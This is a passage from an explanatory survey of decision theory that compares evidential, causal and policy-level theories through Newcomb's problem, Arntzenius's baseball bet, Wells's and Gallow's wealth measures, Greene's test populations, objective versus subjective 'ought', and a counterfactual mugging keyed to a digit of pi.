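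One reply is that a good prior would already allow for its own mistakes. In *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior*, Soto agrees that this helps, but argues that the world is too complex for any prior to cover everything, especially when the world contains other agents. The prior has to end somewhere, and Soto thinks it ends well before an agent knows enough to commit herself forever. Another participant replies that trapped priors are a symptom of faulty reasoning, which updatelessness ought to cure.

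The MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant took a position between these two in the 2021 exchange. Garrabrant partly held that an updateless form of EDT is right for an ideal reasoner, but warned that an agent who pretends to be one risks catastrophe. Demski, who had defended UDT against MacAskill, said it was reasonable to think that updatelessness is doomed and to look for another justification for paying Omega.

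As a compromise, the standpoint could move forward with time, so that an agent always follows the policy that looked best by the beliefs she held a year ago. She would then one-box against anyone who had examined her within the past year, and an error in her beliefs would mislead her for only a year after she discovered it. On a causal score, though, she would still two-box against a predictor who had studied her DNA at birth. To one-box against him, she would need a standpoint from before her birth, when she had no beliefs with which to choose a policy.

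## Which cases to average over once something has been observed

Choosing a standpoint settles what the agent knows when we score her, but we still have to decide whose results to compare with hers. Once she has observed something, we could compare her only with people who observed the same thing, or with everyone who faced the problem. In a well-known example about betting on baseball, followers of EDT do better than others in the narrower comparison but worse in the wider one.

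### The baseball bet

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, dismisses the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument against CDT and describes a problem in which followers of CDT seem to be the rich ones. The Yankees win 90% of a long series of games against the Red Sox. Before each game, the agent must bet on one of the teams. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before she chooses, a perfect predictor tells her whether her bet will win.

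If the predictor says she will win, a bet on the Yankees will bring her $1 and a bet on the Red Sox $2. If the predictor says she will lose, a bet on the Yankees will cost her $2 and a bet on the Red Sox $1. The Red Sox bet is better by $1 in both cases, so EDT always recommends it.

CDT starts from the fact that her bet can't affect the game. If she still thinks the Yankees are 90% likely to win, betting on them is worth 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70, and betting on the Red Sox is worth 0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70. CDT therefore recommends the Yankees.

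| | Told "win" | Told "lose" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bets on the Yankees | 900 bets, +$1 each | 100 bets, −$2 each | +$0.70 |
| 1,000 bets on the Red Sox | 100 bets, +$2 each | 900 bets, −$1 each | −$0.70 |

Red Sox bettors average $1 more than Yankees bettors among people who heard "win", and also among people who heard "lose". But they average $1.40 less overall, because they hear "lose" before 90% of their games, while Yankees bettors hear "win" before 90% of theirs. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. If Red Sox bettors could hear "win" as often as Yankees bettors do, they would average 0.9 × $2 − 0.1 × $1 = $1.70.

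Newcomb's problem has the same pattern with the theories swapped, except that the agent doesn't know what is in her box, whereas the bettor has heard the announcement.

### Ahmed and Price's objections

Arif Ahmed and Huw Price argued for one-boxing in a 2012 reply to Arntzenius. According to Weatherson's *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024), their argument is that everyone can see that one-boxers get more on average, so CDT commits its followers to a foreseeably worse option. If Arntzenius's baseball bet works as he intended, EDT does the same to its followers. Ahmed and Price object that the example is subtly incoherent and averages over the wrong population of acts.

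The example is hard to describe consistently. Suppose an agent resolves to bet on the Yankees if she hears "win" and on the Red Sox if she hears "lose". When the Red Sox are going to win, either prediction would be false, because she would bet on the Yankees and lose after hearing "win", and bet on the Red Sox and win after hearing "lose". An agent who resolves to do the opposite creates the same problem when the Yankees are going to win. The predictor can be perfect only with people who would make the same bet whatever they heard.

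Followers of CDT have a further difficulty if they know their own habits. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, considers a bettor who hears "lose" and expects to bet on the Yankees. She can infer that the Yankees will lose, so CDT recommends betting on the Red Sox. But once she expects to bet on the Red Sox, she can infer that the Yankees will win, so CDT recommends betting on the Yankees again. The traveler in Death in Damascus has the same problem with her two cities.

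CDT recommends betting on the Yankees only if the agent thinks they have more than a 2/3 chance of winning. After hearing "lose", she can think this only if she is less than 1/3 confident that she will bet on them. Arntzenius avoids this constraint by assuming, in a note to the published version of *No Regrets*, that the agent has no beliefs about which bet she will make. The average of $0.70 is therefore what an agent earns if she bets on the Yankees game after game without ever coming to expect that she will.

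The objection about populations would still apply even if we could repair the example. EDT never recommends a bet that the agent expects at the time to do worse. Before the announcement, she expects bets on the Red Sox to lose an average of $0.70, but EDT doesn't recommend them. After the announcement, EDT recommends them, and among people who heard what she heard, the Red Sox bettors do better. Wells accepts this objection, although he rejects EDT. He thinks the example seems to work only if we combine the advice EDT gives after the announcement with the averages that people expect before it.

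An evaluator who scores policies can still use the overall averages. Someone who had to choose one policy for the whole series would bet on the Yankees every time, and EDT would also recommend this before the first announcement. Ahmed and Price deny only that the averages show anything wrong with betting on the Red Sox after hearing the announcement. They would say the same about leaving $1,000 beside a box that the agent can see is full.

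### Three ways of sorting cases

Ahmed and Price need a rule for picking the right population before they can call another one wrong. Schwarz takes up this problem in a blog post about Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. He thinks comparing people's winnings only makes sense if they faced the same choice, and he finds three views about what "the same choice" means.

Ahmed compares people who had the same information when they chose. We could estimate EDT's scores in practice the same way. MacDermott and colleagues suggest watching similar agents in the same decision problem, recording what each observed, did and received, and averaging the results for each combination of observation and act. We wouldn't need to know what caused what, but we would have to ignore some of the agents' information, because no two people know exactly the same things. One participant might know that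 she lives in Paris, another that she has a headache. Neal deals with this by stipulating that nothing a participant in Newcomb's problem knows should change her estimate of the predictor's accuracy, given her choice.

Causal decision theorists, including Schwarz, compare people who faced the same relevant facts outside their control. In Newcomb's problem, this means comparing only people whose opaque boxes had the same contents. Schwarz imagines a dinner at which CDT supporters choose from a five-star menu, while EDT supporters choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT supporters eat better, but nobody would take this as evidence for CDT.

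Supporters of policy-level theories average over everyone who faced the same abstract problem, whatever they saw, so they group an agent who sees a million dollars with one who sees an empty box. Schwarz isn't sure what general rule they use to decide which situations belong together. They need a rule because counterfactual mugging could begin with the coin toss or with Omega's choice between two rules, and the best policy can depend on where it begins.

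The table shows which decision algorithm does best under each view. In the two Newcomb problems, the predictor is right 99% of the time.

| We compare people who had the same... | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb | Baseball bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| information | One-boxers, by $979,000 | Two-boxers, by $1,000 | Red Sox bettors, by $1 |
| facts outside their control | Two-boxers, by $1,000 | Two-boxers, by $1,000 | Yankees bettors, by $1.40 on average |
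| type of problem | One-boxers, by $979,000 | People who leave the $1,000 only if the other box is full, by $979,010 | Yankees bettors, by $1.40 |

EDT recommends the winning choice everywhere in the top row, CDT everywhere in the middle row, and policy-level theories everywhere in the bottom row. Each camp can therefore use the "why aren't you rich?" argument against the other two, and Schwarz accuses all three of begging the question.

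The middle entry for the baseball bet is less straightforward than the others because neither group of bettors does better in every case. For a fixed result, Yankees bettors are $2 ahead if the Yankees win and $4 behind if the Red Sox win. We therefore have to weight the two results by their chances, which gives 0.9 × $2 − 0.1 × $4 = $1.40.

The announcement is also outside the bettor's control by the time she bets. But if we hold both the announcement and the result fixed, everyone left has made the same bet. For example, everyone who hears "win" before a Yankees victory bets on the Yankees, because the predictor is never wrong. A causal decision theorist has to compare these bettors with imaginary people who bet on the Red Sox and proved the predictor wrong.

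Comparing people with the same information has the advantage that an agent can always tell which group she is in. Ahmed also uses it to explain why transparent Newcomb isn't a problem for EDT. If you can see that the box is empty, you can't foreseeably get a million whatever you do, so it doesn't matter that other people saw full boxes and got rich. Schwarz asks why this should be the relevant sense of "foreseeable". Looking inside the box changes a one-boxer's lead of $979,000 into a deficit of $1,000, although no money has moved. Causal decision theorists think a comparison shouldn't change that much when only the agent's knowledge has changed, but evidential decision theorists think it should depend on what the agent knows.

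### Equal opportunities

Wells thinks riches can be evidence of rationality, but only among people who had the same opportunities. He illustrates this with a version of Newcomb's problem called Bluecomb, in which an observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes and leaves it empty for everyone else. If blue-eyed people tend to one-box and other people tend to two-box, one-boxers will be much richer. But the blue-eyed people got their millions for having blue eyes, and those who one-boxed missed out on the $1,000 in the transparent box.

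In a second game, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a check for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. Players can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. On average, people who take it for free gain $1,000 and people who pay lose $2,000. Here the poorer group did choose badly, because both groups got the check equally often.

Wells's condition is weaker than the causalist way of sorting cases. It requires only that neither group got the better boxes more often, not that two players had identical boxes. Newcomb's problem doesn't meet even this condition, because 99% of one-boxers and 1% of two-boxers face a full box.

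One-boxers can reply that the two-boxers did have an opportunity. *Newcomb University*, a short play by Elga (2019), shows why this reply is tempting. Professor Causey works in a building where each electrical outlet scans the brains of people who approach. If the scan predicts that they will touch the outlet, they get a shock, which is slightly worse if they don't touch it. If it predicts that they won't, they get no shock, and touching the outlet would play a pleasant melody. Causey touches every outlet because touching is better in both cases. He is shocked every time, while the students and cats who leave the outlets alone are not. A defender of CDT can say that every outcome available to Causey involved a shock. Elga notes that opponents might define "available" differently.

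In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2019) argues that two-boxers did have an opportunity to get the million, at least if we accept a common view about a puzzle from the free will debate. In one version of the puzzle, a neurosurgeon named Black has put a chip in Jones's brain. The chip detects a pattern that always occurs shortly before Jones decides to vote for McCain. If the pattern appears, Black will make Jones vote for Obama instead. The pattern never appears, and Jones votes for Obama of his own accord. Many philosophers think that Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain, even though Black never interfered.

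Ahmed then turns this into a Newcomb problem. Jones can press button O, which pays $1,000, or button M, which pays nothing. If the chip detects the pattern that precedes a decision to press M, Black adds $1,000,000 to the payment for either button. Jones knows all this, presses O and gets $1,000. Ahmed reasons that Jones could have pressed M, because nobody would have stopped him. He had no opportunity to press M without getting the million, because Black would have made sure that he got it. Ahmed concludes that Jones had an opportunity to get the million.

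Ahmed acknowledges that someone who thinks Jones could have voted for McCain can reject the argument. A two-boxer could also reply that, without the pattern in his brain, Jones was never able to press M. Ahmed considers this reply, but Jones's choice would then hardly seem free. Or two-boxers could stop talking about opportunities and say only that nothing Jones could do when he pressed the button would have caused Black to add the million.

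### A game with a fair coin and a predictor

Wells looked for a game in which the opportunities are equal but EDT and CDT still give different advice. He started from the box with a check or an invoice and added a predictor and a light. After the coin toss decides what is in the box, the predictor forecasts whether the agent will pay $3,000 for the box or take it for free. If the box contains the check and the predictor expects her to take it for free, the predictor turns the light on. If the box contains the invoice and the predictor expects her to pay, the light stays off. In the other two cases, the predictor tosses another coin to decide whether to turn the light on.

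The agent makes two decisions. She first either looks at the light at no cost or pays $2,000 to choose without seeing it. She then either buys the box or takes it for free. The table gives the expected results of the second decision for an agent who has looked, assuming a perfect predictor.

| | Light on | Light off | Average over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the box for $3,000 | +$3,000 | −$3,667 | −$2,000 |
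| Take it for free | +$2,667 | −$4,000 | +$1,000 |

For example, an agent who buys the box when the light is on is certain to find the check, since the predictor would have left the light off if the box had contained the invoice. If she takes it for free when the light is on, it has a one-in-three chance of containing the invoice. Under EDT, anyone who has looked should therefore pay $3,000 for a box she could have for nothing, whether the light is on or off. The advantage of buying is $333 with a perfect predictor and about $224 with one that is 99% accurate.

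The order of the overall averages is reversed for the same reason as in the baseball bet. The light is off for three-quarters of the people who buy the box and on for three-quarters of those who take it for free.

A follower of EDT can work all this out before she looks. If she looks, she will buy the box, and she expects to lose $2,000. If she pays the $2,000 fee to avoid seeing the light, she will take the box for free and expects to lose only $1,000, so she pays it. A follower of CDT looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. The CDT follower finishes $2,000 ahead in each game, although the coin gave both of them the check half the time.

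The fee makes this a stronger case than the baseball bet. A follower of EDT pays it before she observes anything, so nobody can object that the evaluator mixes advice from after the observation with averages from before it. Wells also tried adding a fee to the baseball bet, to silence the predictor for the whole series. But a follower of CDT who can foresee her own choices would pay that fee too, since she can't rely on herself to bet on the Yankees after hearing "lose". She can rely on herself to take the box, because taking it for free is $3,000 better whatever it contains.

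Defenders of EDT might say the agent loses because she can't commit herself. If she could promise to look and then take the box for free, EDT would tell her to do so, and she would do as well as a follower of CDT. Wells replies that followers of CDT can't commit themselves either, so this can't explain why one group ends up poorer than the other.

CDT's critics reason similarly about transparent Newcomb, where followers of CDT would pay to commit to leaving the $1,000 behind and followers of FDT don't need to. Policy-level theories avoid both losses. An agent wastes $3,000 every time she buys the box, so her best policy is never to buy it, and she ends up with $1,000, the same as a follower of CDT.

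### Whether the two players start with the same evidence

In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed (2020) replies that Wells has not presented a decision problem in which followers of EDT do worse than followers of CDT with the same opportunities. Ahmed finds four possible decision problems in Wells's example and argues that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each. He also offers a different case in which followers of CDT end up poorer despite having equal opportunities.

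According to Weatherson, Ahmed complains that the two players know different things at the first stage. One knows that she will use EDT at the second stage, and the other knows that she will use CDT. To compare players who know the same things, we have to sort them by what they expect to do later.

Suppose two players both expect to buy the box if they look. Looking is then worth −$2,000 to each and paying the fee is worth −$1,000, so CDT and EDT both recommend paying. A follower of CDT would also pay if she thought she was about to become a follower of EDT. If both players expect to take the box for free, looking is worth $1,000 and paying the fee is worth −$1,000, so both theories recommend looking. At the second stage, among players who have seen the light in the same state, those who buy the box do better by $333. If we always compare players with the same information, EDT never recommends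 the option that does worse.

But this comparison treats the player's future use of EDT as part of her circumstances, like the coin, whereas Wells would say that it is what we are trying to evaluate. Her rival gets no better boxes, and the player is poorer only because of what she decides at the first stage and what she would have decided at the second.

Weatherson answers that Ahmed's complaint would also undermine the argument for one-boxing. In Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT expects her opaque box to be empty and a follower of EDT expects hers to be full, because each knows what she is going to do. If it is unfair to compare people who have different expectations about their own choices, we can't compare these two either, and one-boxers lose their main evidence against CDT.

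Ahmed could try to distinguish Newcomb's problem from Wells's game. In Newcomb's problem, the players disagree only about the choice they are now making, and they might have had the same evidence before they started to deliberate. In Wells's game, they disagree about a later choice, which is part of the evidence they need for the first one. This distinction would work for players who haven't yet noticed which theory they follow, but it is less convincing for players who know their theory from the start, as Wells's do, because they could predict their choice in Newcomb's problem just as easily. Weatherson has also designed a signaling game to which Ahmed's complaint doesn't apply.

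### Wealth created and wealth held

Wells tried to find a game with equal opportunities, but we might instead look for a measure that allows for unequal ones. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow develops such a measure through a conversation between Erica, a one-boxer, and Chloe, a two-boxer, who have just played Newcomb's problem on a game show. Erica asks Chloe why she isn't rich. Chloe wants to keep some connection between rationality and money, so she can't dismiss the question.

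Chloe first suggests giving both players the same boxes. If a two-boxer's opaque box is full 1% of the time, a one-boxer would have earned $1,000 less from those boxes. Erica objects with a game in which a predictor who is right 80% of the time puts $100 behind whichever of two doors the player is not expected to open. If Chloe always opens the black door, she averages $20, but would have averaged $80 by opening the white one. If she always opens the white door, she would have done better with the black one by the same amount. Both choices therefore fail Chloe's test, and it seems wrong that a player should have no rational option.

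Chloe then lets players randomize. If she opens each door half the time, the money is behind each door half the time, and she calculates that every strategy would average $50. Erica points out that Chloe would average $20, because the predictor can foresee each of her picks.

The underlying problem is that Chloe can't change the player's choices while keeping both the contents of the boxes and the predictor's accuracy the same. In Newcomb's problem, someone who one-boxed with a two-boxer's boxes would find the opaque box empty 99% of the time, so the predictor would be wrong 99% of the time. Chloe considers comparing the players as if neither were predictable, but Erica gives another game as a counterexample. Envelope Y contains $20, and envelope X contains $100 if a 90% accurate predictor expected the player to take Y, and nothing otherwise. The proposal tells Chloe to take X in seven games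 out of eight. She would average $11.25, while someone who always took Y would get $20. Her choices would do as well as anyone's if nobody could predict her, but she knows that the predictor can.

Chloe finally stops trying to equalize opportunities and changes what she measures. An heir's fortune is poor evidence that she invests wisely, because most of the money was there before she made any decisions. We should ask how much more she has than she would have had if she had chosen differently. For a choice between two acts, A and B, the wealth that A creates on average is

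W(A) = Σ P(K | A) × [U(A and K) − U(B and K)]

where each K is a way things might be that the agent can't influence. The probabilities are the ones EDT uses, so each player is judged on the games she should expect to face. The comparison in brackets is causal, because it holds K fixed while changing the act. Chloe recommends the act that creates more wealth, or destroys less.

| Game | Choice | Average wealth held | Average wealth created |
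|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem (99%) | One box | $990,000 | −$1,000 |
| | Two boxes | $11,000 | +$1,000 |
| Doors (80%) | Either door | $20 | −$60 |
| Envelopes (90%) | X | $10 | −$10 |
| | Y | $20 | −$70 |

In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer has on average $11,000 in front of her and takes all of it, while a one-boxer has $991,000 in front of her and leaves behind $1,000 that she could have taken. In the problem where both doors destroy $60, a player may open either one, and her loss is forgivable because she can't avoid it.

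Erica suggests measuring how much each player's fortune grows after she chooses, which would credit the one-boxer with the million. Chloe replies that the predictor could have paid the million into the one-boxer's bank account the day before, as in the version Greene uses. Her fortune would then not grow when she refused the $1,000, although nothing important about her decision had changed. Comparing her fortune with what she would otherwise have had gives the same answer in both versions.

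In the envelope case, following the proposal costs Chloe money, because she recommends X, which leaves her with $10 on average instead of $20. She accepts that being rational can make people poor, and says Y is worse because someone who takes it passes up an envelope worth $90 on average. Erica finds this silly, and people who want only money have an obvious reason to agree with her. She also insists that she earned the million by giving up the $1,000. Chloe answers that the predictor could have made every prediction before the first game, so nothing Erica did caused any of the boxes to be full. Erica agrees but thinks it is enough that one-boxing is evidence of a full box, and the conversation ends there.

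An evaluator who uses Gallow's measure, wealth created, still has to choose which cases to average over. In the baseball bet, before the announcement, betting on the Yankees creates an average of $1.40 and betting on the Red Sox destroys the same amount, so the Yankees bet is better. If the agent has heard "win" and bets on the Yankees, they will win, and she will gain $1 where a Red Sox bet would have lost $1, so she creates $2. If she instead bets on the Red Sox, they will win, and she will gain $2 where a Yankees bet would have lost $2, so she creates $4. After "lose", a bet on the Yankees destroys $4 and a bet on the Red Sox destroys $2. The Red Sox bet is now better by $2 whichever announcement she hears, so the ranking depends on whether the evaluator compares only people who heard the same announcement.

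## The agent's knowledge against the analyst's knowledge

In the baseball bet, the bettor knows whether she heard "win" or "lose", but an analyst who averages over the whole series ignores this. Usually the analyst knows more than the agent, because he wrote the problem and can decide how a coin lands or what is in a box before the agent finds out. An evaluator therefore has to say whose knowledge defines the cases, as well as when to take the score.

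### Two separate choices in counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, an agent who would pay when asked loses $100 if the coin lands tails and receives $10,000 if it lands heads. Nesov's version starts after the coin has landed tails, so the reader knows the result from the beginning. If an analyst treats this result as a fixed part of the problem, he will value a policy of paying at −$100 even when he evaluates it from before the toss, because he counts only cases in which the coin will land tails.

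| Score for paying | Before the toss | After tails |
|---|---|---|
| Using the agent's information | +$4,950 | −$100 |
| Using the information of an analyst who has stipulated tails | −$100 | −$100 |

Refusing scores $0 in all four cells, so paying does better only in the top left. The agent's score falls because she learns the result, while the analyst's stays the same because he already knew it. Evaluating early is therefore not enough to make paying score higher than refusing. The evaluator also has to treat the result as unknown, and can then score paying at $4,950 even after the coin has landed.

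An analyst who stipulated heads would score paying at $10,000. The agent's $4,950 is the average of the two informed scores, weighted by the chances of heads and tails. She can't use either informed score to choose a policy before the toss, because she doesn't know how the coin will land. MacAskill and Demski's dispute over Bomb is partly about whether to score by the agent's knowledge or the analyst's.

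### An agent who is wrong about the predictor

An analyst may also know that the agent is mistaken. Suppose an agent who follows EDT thinks the predictor in Newcomb's problem is 99% accurate, but the predictor is right only half the time, whatever people choose. The agent takes one box, expecting $990,000. In fact, one-boxers average $500,000 and two-boxers $501,000, because one-boxing does better only if the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate.

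To see whether EDT or her belief is to blame for the lost $1,000, we can change the belief and keep the theory.

| True accuracy | Accuracy she believes | EDT's advice | Average payoff | Cost of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Two boxes | $501,000 | None |
| 50% | 99% | One box | $500,000 | $1,000 |
| 99% | 99% | One box | $990,000 | None |
| 99% | 50% | Two boxes | $11,000 | $979,000 |

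If she had correctly believed that the predictor was guessing, EDT would have told her to take both boxes, so the loss counts against her belief rather than the algorithm. CDT recommends two-boxing in every row, so its followers avoid the $1,000 loss in the second row, but they would also have taken both boxes if her belief had been true.

The answer changes if the algorithm supplies its own beliefs. If a designer gives a UDT agent a prior that makes it trust every predictor it meets, the mistake is part of the design, and someone choosing between designs should count the utility the agent loses because of it.

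The table also shows that one of the two possible mistakes costs far more than the other. Suppose the agent is unsure whether the predictor is 99% accurate or just guessing. One-boxing earns her $979,000 more on average than two-boxing in the first case and $1,000 less in the second, so EDT recommends it if she gives the first case more than one chance in 980. An agent who one-boxes against a guessing predictor therefore need not have been very confident that he was accurate.

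A false belief can still be reasonable, so an analyst who wants to criticize the agent's reasoning has to know whether it was. Bronfman argues in *Rationality in Hindsight* that a failed prediction is often some evidence that making it was irrational. For example, a reviewer might have exactly the evidence about the predictor that the agent had. He thinks it 70% likely that this evidence justified 80% confidence that the predictor was accurate, and 30% likely that it justified only 40% confidence. He then learns that the predictor was guessing. This result had a 20% chance under the first hypothesis and a 60% chance under the second, so his confidence in the first should fall from 70% to 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.18), or about 44%.

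Judging someone by facts she couldn't have known looks like hindsight bias, and it seems unfair because good evidence is sometimes misleading. Bronfman replies that we should treat ideal reasoning like the opinion of an expert who has the same evidence as we do but reasons better. For example, we would be more confident that a ruling was legal if we learned that an excellent lawyer thought so. If ideal reasoning deserves at least as much trust, a claim about what the evidence supported is also a prediction about the world, and facts about the world can be evidence against it.

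### Greene's test population

The misinformed agent illustrates what Greene considers the largest obstacle to his idea of testing decision theories by experiment. Most decision theorists define a decision problem by what the agent believes, but an experiment's results depend on what is true. Greene thinks it would be absurd to demand that a theory do well despite false beliefs, like demanding that a flu treatment cure patients who only think they have the flu. His solution has three steps.

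1. Describe the agent's beliefs in as much detail as the problem requires. The misinformed agent believes that the predictor is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers.
2. Imagine a population for whom these beliefs match the real chances. In this population, 99% of one-boxers find the opaque box full and 99% of two-boxers find it empty.
3. Work out the average result for each choice or theory. One-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000.

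The real predictor's poor record doesn't affect these averages. If an agent is unsure how accurate the predictor is, the test population can reflect her uncertainty. For example, if she thinks it 60% likely that he is 99% accurate and 40% likely that he is guessing, we send 60% of the population to a 99% accurate predictor and 40% to one who guesses. One-boxers then average $794,000 and two-boxers $207,000.

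Greene argues that decision theorists have been doing this for decades without saying so. When Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem, he described a being with a record of successful predictions, in whose powers "you have enormous confidence", but he didn't say how often it would be right about the choice between the boxes. Since confidence can be misplaced, we can't infer from his description what one-boxers would receive. People who say that one-boxers get rich are talking about a population in which the agent's confidence is justified.

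The procedure needs probabilities, but an agent may know the possible outcomes of a choice without having any idea how likely they are. The evaluator then has no probabilities to give the test population. Greene replies that this shouldn't affect the cases where we do have probabilities. Someone who uses a special rule for choosing in complete ignorance, such as minimizing the largest possible regret, doesn't use it when she knows the odds.

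Death in Damascus causes a different problem. The traveler comes to expect Death in whichever city she leans towards, so her beliefs keep changing while she deliberates, and the population that would match them keeps changing too. Greene concludes that we may be unable to build a suitable population for scoring her acts. We can still score theories. If Death is almost never wrong, nearly everyone dies whatever theory they follow, but if one city is more pleasant, the theory that sends people there gives them a better last day.

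We also have to decide which beliefs to match. Weatherson noted that followers of CDT and EDT have different expectations about the opaque box. The table shows what happens if we build a population to match each of these expectations, and another to match their shared belief about the predictor.

| The population matches... | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| the CDT follower's belief that her box is 1% likely to be full | $10,000 | $11,000 |
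| the EDT follower's belief that her box is 99% likely to be full | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| their shared belief that the predictor is right 99% of the time | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Greene uses the shared belief. This seems natural, since the players disagree about the boxes only because they expect to choose differently. But it won't persuade a two-boxer, who thinks a fair test must give both groups the same boxes. Greene's procedure removes the effects of false beliefs from the comparison but leaves open what else the evaluator should hold fixed.

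### Objective and subjective "ought"

Philosophers distinguish two senses of "ought" that correspond to what the analyst and the agent know. What someone objectively ought to do depends on the facts, including those she doesn't know, while what she subjectively ought to do depends on her information. *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (Mason 2013) discusses the best-known example, from Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, has three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it and the other will kill him, but she can't tell which is which.

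Suppose B is the cure, so objectively Jill ought to prescribe it. But if relief is worth 80, a complete cure 100 and death −1,000, then given her information A has an expected utility of 80, while B and C each have 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −450. She should clearly prescribe A, although she knows it isn't the best drug. Trying to maximize her chance of doing what is objectively best would be a terrible policy, because it would lead her to prescribe B or C, which each have a 50% chance of being the best drug, while A has none.

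Fred Feldman rejects this verdict. Discussing a case with the same structure, he insists that the doctor ought to prescribe whichever drug would in fact be best. Mason thinks the example alone can't refute Feldman, and suggests that we use "ought" and "right" in different ways depending on what we are interested in. Someone who later discovers that the patient's blood type determines which drug is the cure might say that B would have been the right choice, because she wants to do better next time. The patient might say that Jill did the right thing by giving him A, because he wants doctors to take sensible risks.

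The objective sense is therefore useful for scoring results and learning from them, and the subjective sense for guiding and judging a chooser. The −$100 in the bottom left of the mugging table is the correct objective score for paying, but the agent can't act on it before the toss. Likewise, the misinformed agent objectively ought to take both boxes, but that doesn't mean she chose badly.

Muñoz and Spencer argue in *Knowledge of Objective ‘Oughts’* that we have to give up the idea that the objective "ought" should guide the decision as soon as the agent knows what it requires. Jill, for example, already knows that she objectively ought not to prescribe A.

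The subjective sense needs a further choice, because an agent's information could mean the beliefs she has or the beliefs she should have. Jackson uses her actual beliefs, because he wanted a theory to guide action and thought that a guide must be present to the agent's mind. Mason objects that these beliefs might be crazy, and prefers to ask what a reasonable person would believe in the agent's position. If the misinformed agent trusts the predictor only because she liked his hat, one-boxing is right by Jackson's standard but perhaps not by Mason's. As Mason admits, an unreasonable person may be unable to follow the second standard.

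In an example from the philosopher Holly Smith, even the subjective "ought" depends on someone else's knowledge. Harry, another doctor, can choose between three treatments. Any of them might cure his patient, but the patient could lose the use of a foot with the first, his left hand with the second or his right hand with the third, each a worse loss than the one before. Harry has no idea how likely any of these outcomes is. A colleague who knows the probabilities tells him only that the first treatment is not the best choice given those probabilities. Harry might sensibly choose it anyway, since he can't tell which of the other two is better. Mason notes that the example doesn't work if Harry's own beliefs set the standard. The colleague's remark is then about what would be best for someone with the colleague's information.

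An adviser who knew everything would tell Jill to prescribe either B or C, but she can't predict which. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can predict the advice. A friend who could see into the opaque box and wanted her to leave with as much money as possible would tell her to take both boxes, whatever he saw. Greene cites a principle, proposed by Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve, that you should choose an option now if you can infer that you would regard it as best whatever full information revealed. Two-boxers can use this principle against EDT, whose followers would take both boxes if they could see inside. But Greene points out that the principle requires only that a theory give the same advice in the ordinary and transparent versions, so a theory that recommends one-boxing in both can satisfy it.

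### A mugging that depends on a digit of pi

So far, the analyst has known facts that could have been different. Now suppose Omega replaces the coin with the 10,000th digit of pi after the decimal point. If the digit is even, Omega asks for $100. If it is odd, Omega pays $10,000 to an agent who would have paid if it were even. An agent who can't calculate the digit gives each possibility a 50% chance, so for her a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950. An analyst with a computer finds that the digit is 8 and scores paying at −$100.

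Bloom and Demski's *Logical Uncertainty* defines this kind of ignorance as uncertainty about what one's beliefs imply, or about the result of a computation. Although the coin could have landed heads, the digit could not have been odd, so the universe in which Omega pays $10,000 is impossible. The digit was also always even, so an ex ante score can only mean a score from before someone calculated the digit, and the evaluator has to specify who.

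Repeating the problem doesn't remove the difficulty. If a thousand agents face Omega with the same digit, those who pay all lose $100. If each agent faces a different digit, chosen at random, about half the digits will be odd and payers will gain about $4,950 on average. But Omega might deliberately pick even digits, and then paying would lose money every time. Payers break even if one in 101 of the digits Omega uses is odd. A commenter on the forum post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues that Omega's method of choosing matters here, though it doesn't with a quantum coin. The commenter would treat the digit as random if Omega could prove that it chose the digit for some unrelated reason, such as people having ten fingers.

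The main argument in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* for counting the impossible universe concerns an AI that can't calculate the digit. The AI has to write a program to face Omega in its place, and it receives whatever the program wins. The program will have as much computing power as it needs, so the AI only has to decide whether the program should pay. This amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The AI should accept the bet, so it should write a program that pays even after proving that the digit is even. If the AI later gets that computing power itself and refuses to pay, it does something it would not have let its program do.

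*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) describes the same conflict. According to the notes, an agent that can't work out the digit should agree to pay, and one that finds it as obvious as 1 = 1 should refuse, yet the first agent would want to build a successor that pays. The notes propose an agent that pays in the mugging but still calculates the digit when someone offers it an ordinary bet. On the bet that the AI's program faced, accepting without calculating is worth $4,950, while calculating first and accepting only if the digit is odd is worth $5,000. In the mugging, an agent that calculates first and refuses when the digit is even gets nothing whether the digit is odd or even, because Omega foresees the refusal.

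Another argument is that the two kinds of ignorance can be hard to tell apart. One commenter imagines a safe that contains a record of some ordinary fact and has a combination that can be found only by solving a mathematical problem. Not knowing the contents is ordinary ignorance, but the agent could end it by doing mathematics. It would be strange if her policy had to depend on whether Omega asked about the contents or the combination.

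Critics reply that the problem may not make sense. When the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what the agent would have done after checking that it was even, but anyone who checked correctly would have found that it was odd. With a coin, Omega can run the agent's program with "tails" as the input. It could do something similar here if the agent took Omega's word for the digit, but not if she calculated it herself. Nor can Omega assume that the digit is even and deduce what she would do, because in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, including that she pays and that she refuses. One suggestion is that Omega should accept whichever conclusion has the shorter proof. Another commenter objects that if the digit were easy to calculate, the shortest proofs might all rely on the contradiction, and the agent could lose $10,000 for a reason unrelated to her willingness to pay.

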